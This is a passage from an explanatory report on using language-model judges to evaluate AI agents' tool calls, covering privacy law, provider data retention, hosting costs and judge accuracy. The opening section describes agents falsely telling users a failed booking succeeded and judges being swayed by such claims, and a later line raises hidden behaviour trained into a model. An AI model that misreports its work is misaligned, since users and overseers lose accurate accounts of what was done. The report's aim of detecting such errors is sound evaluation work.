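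A researcher could measure this bias by changing only the agent's last message. Suppose the agent tried to book the meeting with Dana Reyes and got an error. One version of the record would end with "Your meeting is booked", and the other with "I couldn't book the meeting". The booking failed in both, so the judge should fail both on task completion. If it passes the first version more often, the difference is the effect of the agent's claim. The judge should still consider the message when it assesses honesty, since only the second version tells the user the truth.

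Tool results can be misleading too. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to copy a part number from a screenshot into a note. It got several characters wrong, but the tool that created the note reported success because it could not check the number. A judge that looked only for error messages would pass this run. To catch the mistake, a judge has to compare the note with the screenshot.

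## Open-weight judges for data that cannot leave an organisation

A company that runs an open-weight judge on its own machines can score private records without sending them to another company, and nobody else can change or withdraw the judge. This is a realistic option, since the larger Qwen3 judges agreed with proprietary ones on at least 80% of verdicts. But the company has to pay for hardware and handle security, and zero-retention contracts now offer some of the same protection. It also gains much less privacy if the agent runs on an outside provider's model.

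### What a tool-call record exposes

Suppose a bank's agent handles a call about a card payment. A judge that scores the call may see all of the following.

| Part of the record | Invented example | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "This is Dana Reyes. I don't recognise the $184.73 payment." | The customer's name and her dispute |
| Tool schema | `flag_payment(account_id, risk_band, override_limit)` | How the bank's fraud system works |
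| Tool call | `account_id="4471-0926"` | Her account number |
| Tool result | Her last 50 payments, including one to a clinic | Private facts that have nothing to do with the request |

The tool result exposes the most, and it is also the evidence that often helps a judge.

With a proprietary judge, the bank's evaluation software sends the record to the provider in a prompt. If the software is itself a hosted service, the company that runs it also receives a copy. The provider runs the judge, may scan the prompt for misuse, and may log the prompt and the reply. An employee may read anything the scan flags.

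A local judge removes these copies only if the rest of the system is local too. Laskar and colleagues present their test method as suitable for a company's own tools and logs, but it uses Google and OpenAI models to turn text into speech, so customers' words would leave the company before reaching any judge.

If the bank's agent already runs on a proprietary model, that model's provider has already received the record. A local judge still avoids sending out a second copy. It can also save the bank from adding a second provider, which the bank would otherwise often need to get a judge from a different model family than the agent's.

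### Legal duties in the EU and the US

Under EU law, the bank is the controller of its customers' data because it decides why and how to use them. A company that runs a judge on the bank's behalf is normally a processor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), allows the bank to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. The bank and the processor need a contract that limits the processor to the bank's documented instructions, and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021) contains standard clauses for one. If the processor passes data to subcontractors, the bank remains responsible for checking that the protection is good enough.

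Sending the data outside the European Economic Area requires a further legal basis. *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), sets out the options. They include an official decision that the receiving country protects data adequately, and safeguards such as binding corporate rules.

The EU adopted such a decision for the United States in July 2023, and its General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). The US Supreme Court has since ruled against the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps to enforce the arrangement. The privacy group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for transfers. EU and US officials disagreed with that view in November 2026 (Duball,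 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Companies can still rely on the arrangement for now, but they would not need it for a language-model judge that runs inside the EU.

The GDPR still applies when the bank hosts the judge in-house. The bank needs a lawful reason to use customer records for evaluation, must limit who can read them, and must delete them when it no longer needs them.

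In the US, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to hospitals and health insurers, among others. An outside company that handles identifiable health information for them must sign a business associate agreement (BAA) before it receives any. A hospital that runs a judge on its own machines with its own staff doesn't need a BAA for that judge.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer BAAs, but these do not cover every feature. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, its agreement covers ordinary requests but not batch processing, which would otherwise suit judging a day's records overnight. Anthropic also bars health information from the schemas used to enforce strict tool calls or a fixed output format, because it stores these schemas separately, with weaker protection than prompts. A hospital therefore cannot list patients' names as permitted values in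 such a schema, but it can paste the agent's tool schemas into the judge's prompt as ordinary text.

### What the providers keep

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train their models on paying business customers' prompts unless the customer agrees. They differ in how long they keep the prompts.

OpenAI keeps prompts and replies in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, though approved customers can have them left out. This zero-retention option does not cover OpenAI's evaluation, batch and file services, which keep data until the customer deletes it. A company with a zero-retention contract could therefore still leave customer records on OpenAI's servers by running its judge through the evaluation service.

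Anthropic's pages differ on its standard retention period. *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion within 30 days, while the newer API documentation says conversations are not retained by default. An organisation's contract with Anthropic should settle which applies. Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

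Google's rules depend on the service. According to Google Cloud, the company may log prompts on that service that its classifiers flag, and authorised employees may read them, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Google keeps data for longer on the simpler Gemini API, where it stores all prompts and outputs for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page. Customers on Google's developer forum quote a zero-retention option for this API in *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, but several could not work out how to apply.

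| Service | What the provider keeps by default | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and replies for up to 30 days | With approval, but not for evaluations, batches or files |
| Claude API, most models | Nothing, or up to 30 days; flagged data for up to 2 years | By agreement, but not for batches or files |
| Claude Fable and Mythos | Prompts and replies for at least 30 days | A temporary option for eligible Fable customers |
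| Gemini on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days; cached data for up to 24 hours | Possible with the right contract and settings |
| Gemini API | Prompts and replies for 55 days | On request |

Default settings can create further copies of the data. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that one of its interfaces stores conversations unless the developer sets `store = false`. Gemini API projects created since 26 October 2026 keep developer logs for up to 55 days unless someone turns logging off or shortens the period, according to Google's *Data logging and sharing*. Google also offers discounts of up to 50% to developers who let it use their data to improve its products. A team trying to cut the cost of its judge could accept without realising that the offer covers customer records.

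The terms also change quickly. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Microsoft and other companies restricted internal use as a result, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). In August, OpenAI previewed a system that monitors for misuse without letting OpenAI see customers' prompts (*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Axios, 2026). Anthropic then announced a similar system, which keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

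The requirement still applies, despite Willing's headline. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists a 30-day minimum for Fable 5.1 and for Fable 5.2, which was released in November. Eligible customers can use zero retention with their own internal applications until the new system is ready for them, but Anthropic can change or withdraw this option.

### A judge that does not change

An open-weight judge is a set of files, so a company can keep using the same version for years. If the agent's pass rate drops from 80% to 75% after an update to the agent, the company can rule out a change in the judge as the cause.

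Verma and colleagues describe the GPT-5.4 judge in AgentJudgeBench as a non-reproducible version hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It gave its own plans unusually high scores for the order of calls, but they cannot rerun it to check why. Other researchers can reanalyse the published verdicts but can't collect new ones from the same GPT-5.4. They can, however, download and rerun the study's open-weight judges, such as QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B.

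To reproduce a judge's verdicts, the company needs to keep the model files and record the prompt, the software version, the numerical precision and settings such as temperature. Small numerical differences between machines can still flip a borderline verdict, so the company should rerun a fixed set of records after any change to the system.

### Memory and cost

The memory that a model's weights need depends on the number of parameters and on how many bits store each one:

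$$\text{memory in GB} = \text{parameters in billions} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Models commonly use 16 bits per parameter. Reducing this to 4 bits, a form of quantisation, cuts the memory needed by three quarters. The table applies the formula to judges from the three main studies.

| Judge | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40 GB | 10 GB |
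| Qwen3-32B or QwQ-32B | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 240 GB | 60 GB |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 794 GB | about 199 GB |

One data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory could hold any of the first three at 16 bits. Qwen 3.5-397B, which matched the expert majority on 87 of 100 trajectories in the Apple study, would need at least ten of these GPUs at 16 bits or three at 4 bits. Qwen3 8B would fit on many desktop computers, but the evidence for it is much weaker because Laskar and colleagues compared the Qwen3 judges only with other judges.

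The judge also needs working memory for the text it reads. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, each of which stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers for every token. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, one token takes

$$2 \times 64 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.26 \text{ MB}$$

A trajectory of 32,000 tokens therefore needs about 8.4 GB. An 80 GB processor has room for only one such trajectory at a time with 16-bit weights, but about seven with 4-bit weights.

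Quantisation can change a judge's verdicts, so published agreement figures may not apply to a 4-bit copy. A developer should score the same few hundred records with both versions and count how many verdicts change in each direction.

Whether a local judge is cheaper depends mostly on how much work it gets. Suppose, with invented prices, that a server and its upkeep cost $3,000 a month and a provider charges 1 cent per judgement. The two options cost the same at

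$$\frac{\$3{,}000}{\$0.01} = 300{,}000 \text{ judgements a month}$$

or about 10,000 a day. A company that judges 500 calls a day would pay the provider only $150 a month, so it would need a reason other than cost to buy a server.

### Alternatives to hosting a judge

A zero-retention contract may be enough for a company mainly worried about a provider storing its data. It won't satisfy a rule that forbids data from leaving the organisation, because the provider's computers still process every prompt. Willing advises buyers to ask who holds the encryption keys, whether the provider keeps metadata and safety signals, and which countries' authorities can reach the servers.

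Companies can also use proprietary models through a cloud provider they already trust with their data. This can reduce the number of companies involved, but the model developer's rules may still apply. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its Fable and Mythos models on every platform. According to its documentation, the retained data stay in the cloud provider's environment, but Google Cloud's terms require customers who use Claude Fable 5 to share the data with Anthropic. A company should get written clarification of whether Anthropic receives the data before sending any customer records.

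An organisation can also run an open-weight judge on a cloud provider's hardware. Google Cloud turns off prompt logging by default for the open models it hosts. The data still leave the organisation's machines, but it doesn't have to buy or run a server. The organisation should check whether the provider lets it keep using a particular version of the model.

A company can also remove personal data before it sends a record to a judge, for example by blanking out every name and number or by replacing each with a consistent label, such as ACCOUNT_1. But this can hide the error that the judge is supposed to find.

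| What happened | With values blanked out | With consistent labels |
|---|---|---|
| The agent swapped two digits in an account number | The judge can't see the error | The judge sees two different accounts |
| The user wrote "Dana" and the agent wrote "Dana Reyes" | The call looks correct | The call may look wrong if the software treats them as two people |
| The agent booked a meeting on a public holiday | The judge can't see the error | The judge can't see the error if the date is also a label |

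Consistent labels are usually better for checking arguments. The data generally remain personal data for the company that can reverse the labels, and the tool schemas still reveal how its systems work. To measure how much removal reduces accuracy, the company can have a local judge score the same records before and after removal, and have a person review the verdicts that change.

### Security, licences and restrictions on models

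A company that hosts a judge has to secure the server, which is an attractive target because it receives records from every customer the agent deals with. The company has to install security updates, restrict access and delete old logs. It should also download model files only from the developer's official page and block the server from connecting to the internet. A small company with no one to do this work may be safer with a well-run provider.

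Licences are a smaller obstacle. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Meta's Llama licences have more conditions, including a requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users get a separate licence.

Some organisations ban models from certain countries, most often China, which would rule out Qwen. When an organisation runs Qwen on its own disconnected server, no records go to Alibaba, the developer, so a ban meant only to stop data transfers has little purpose there. But the organisation may also worry that the developer trained hidden behaviour into the model, and isolating the server does not rule that out. GPT-OSS-120B, an American alternative, came closest to the human verdicts in AgentJudgeBench, although the figures behind that ranking have an unexplained discrepancy.

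### Small judges with special training

A small model trained for judging would be cheap to host, but the results so far are mixed. Verma and colleagues report that Prometheus 2, an open-weight judge trained to assess the quality of text, scored 20 to 30 points below the general-purpose judges on AgentJudgeBench. Averaged over all generators and difficulty levels, its alignment without the gold label was 62.9%, compared with 85.2% for the six main judges. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have scored about 83%.

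So Prometheus 2 must have marked down many plans that the programmatic scorer rated as correct. Its scale of 1 to 5 may explain part of the gap, because if it often gave correct plans a 4, for example, its alignment could be much lower even if it ranked the plans well. The result is still a good reason not to assume that training on text quality carries over to tool calls.

ToolRM is a family of small judges trained on tool calls themselves. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, collected conversations with known correct calls from seven public datasets and had five models write alternative responses. A fixed rule scored each response. It gave 0 if the number of calls was wrong or a call appeared twice. Otherwise, it compared each correct call with the best-matching call to the same tool:

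$$s = \frac{\text{number of arguments with the same name and value}}{\text{number of different argument names in the two calls}}$$

The response's score is the average of $s$ over the correct calls. For the meeting with Dana Reyes, a booking at 3 am has two of three arguments right and scores 0.67. An email to Dana scores 0 because it uses the wrong tool.

Li and colleagues then built 30,000 pairs of responses to the same request, each with one response that scored higher than the other. The judge compares the two, writes out its reasoning and picks the better one. In training, it makes several attempts at each pair and receives a reward, $r$, of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to how it did relative to the group:

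$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

For example, if two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so rare successes on a difficult pair have a large effect.

They tested the judges on 2,983 pairs from BFCL tasks, which they had kept out of the training data. The table shows accuracy over all pairs and on the multi-turn tasks, where every judge in the table did worse.

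| Judge | All pairs | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | 57.6% | 33.5% |
| The same model after ToolRM training | 71.9% | 52.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 71.2% | 61.2% |

The training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score above that of Claude 4 Sonnet, a much larger model that newer Claude models have since replaced. ToolRM leads InternLM2-7B-Reward, an older model that gives each response a single number, by only about 21 pairs. But the scoring favours InternLM2, because ToolRM had to choose correctly with the responses in both orders. Random guessing would score 25% for ToolRM and 50% for InternLM2. ToolRM may therefore be the better judge on multi-turn tasks too, even though it scored lower on them.

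Most deployed systems can't use ToolRM directly, because it needs two responses to compare and the agent usually produces only one. ToolRM also learned to choose the better response even when both were wrong. It would rank the 3 am booking above the email, but a company needs to know that the 3 am booking is unacceptable. Li and colleagues tried training a judge to score single responses, but it learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data and did poorly on new kinds of tasks.

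ToolRM is better suited to improving an agent's answer before any call runs. Li and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model write up to 16 responses to each of 823 requests and used ToolRM to choose among them. This raised accuracy by 3.2 points over a single response, and with 16 responses ToolRM did 1.3 points better than the same judge before training. In another test, having the agent revise its response using ToolRM's criticism raised accuracy by 11.4 points. The untrained judge's criticism produced most of that gain, but ToolRM did 2.0 points better and wrote about a third as much text, so it would take less compute to run.

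AgentJudgeBench did not include ToolRM, so ToolRM's results can't be compared with those of GPT-OSS or QwQ. More recent evidence on specialised judges is not encouraging. In a 2026 test of argument values by Ma, Wang and colleagues, two specialised scoring models tended to reject correct default values, as the general models did. For now, a general-purpose open-weight model is the safer choice for pass/fail verdicts.

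### A procedure for an organisation

Verma and colleagues advise against relying on any single judge, and recommend adding programmatic checks and human review. A bank with private records could do this as follows:

1. **Check the data flow.** List every company that receives the agent's records, including the agent's own provider and any hosted evaluation software. Decide which records must stay in-house.
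2. **Run code first.** Check each call against its schema for missing arguments, wrong types and unknown tools. Add rules that always apply, such as a ban on refunds larger than the original payment. The judge does not need to see calls that fail.
3. **Label a small sample.** Have two employees who are allowed to see the data each review 200 randomly chosen records that passed the code checks. At 10.8 minutes a record, the average in the audit of BFCL and τ²-Bench, this takes each of them 36 hours.
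4. **Compare local judges on the sample.** Try at least two from different model families, since a judge may favour agents from its own, as the Qwen judge did. Calculate how often each judge passes bad calls and fails good ones, and compare its accuracy with that of a judge that passes everything.
5. **Fix the judge.** Save the model files, prompt, software version and settings, and set a date for deleting the judge's logs.
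6. **Send doubtful cases to a person.** These include records on which two judges disagree, and any call that could cause serious harm, whatever the verdict. Reviewers should also check some randomly chosen passes, because judges can share mistakes.
7. **Label new records regularly.** Use them to correct the judge's pass rate and to check whether its error rates have changed.

The sample in step 3 may contain too few bad calls. If the agent is right 90% of the time, 200 records include only about 20 errors. A judge that passes two of them has a measured false positive rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 30%. The bank can create more bad examples by inserting faults, such as a swapped digit in an account number, into correct records. It should report results on these examples separately, because artificial faults may be easier to find than real ones.

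The random checks in step 6 can be useful even if they are small. If reviewers check 60 randomly chosen passes and find no bad calls, the bank can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all passes are bad. That may be good enough for booking meetings. For refunds, the bank would probably want a lower limit, and checking 300 random passes without finding a bad call would lower it to about 1%.
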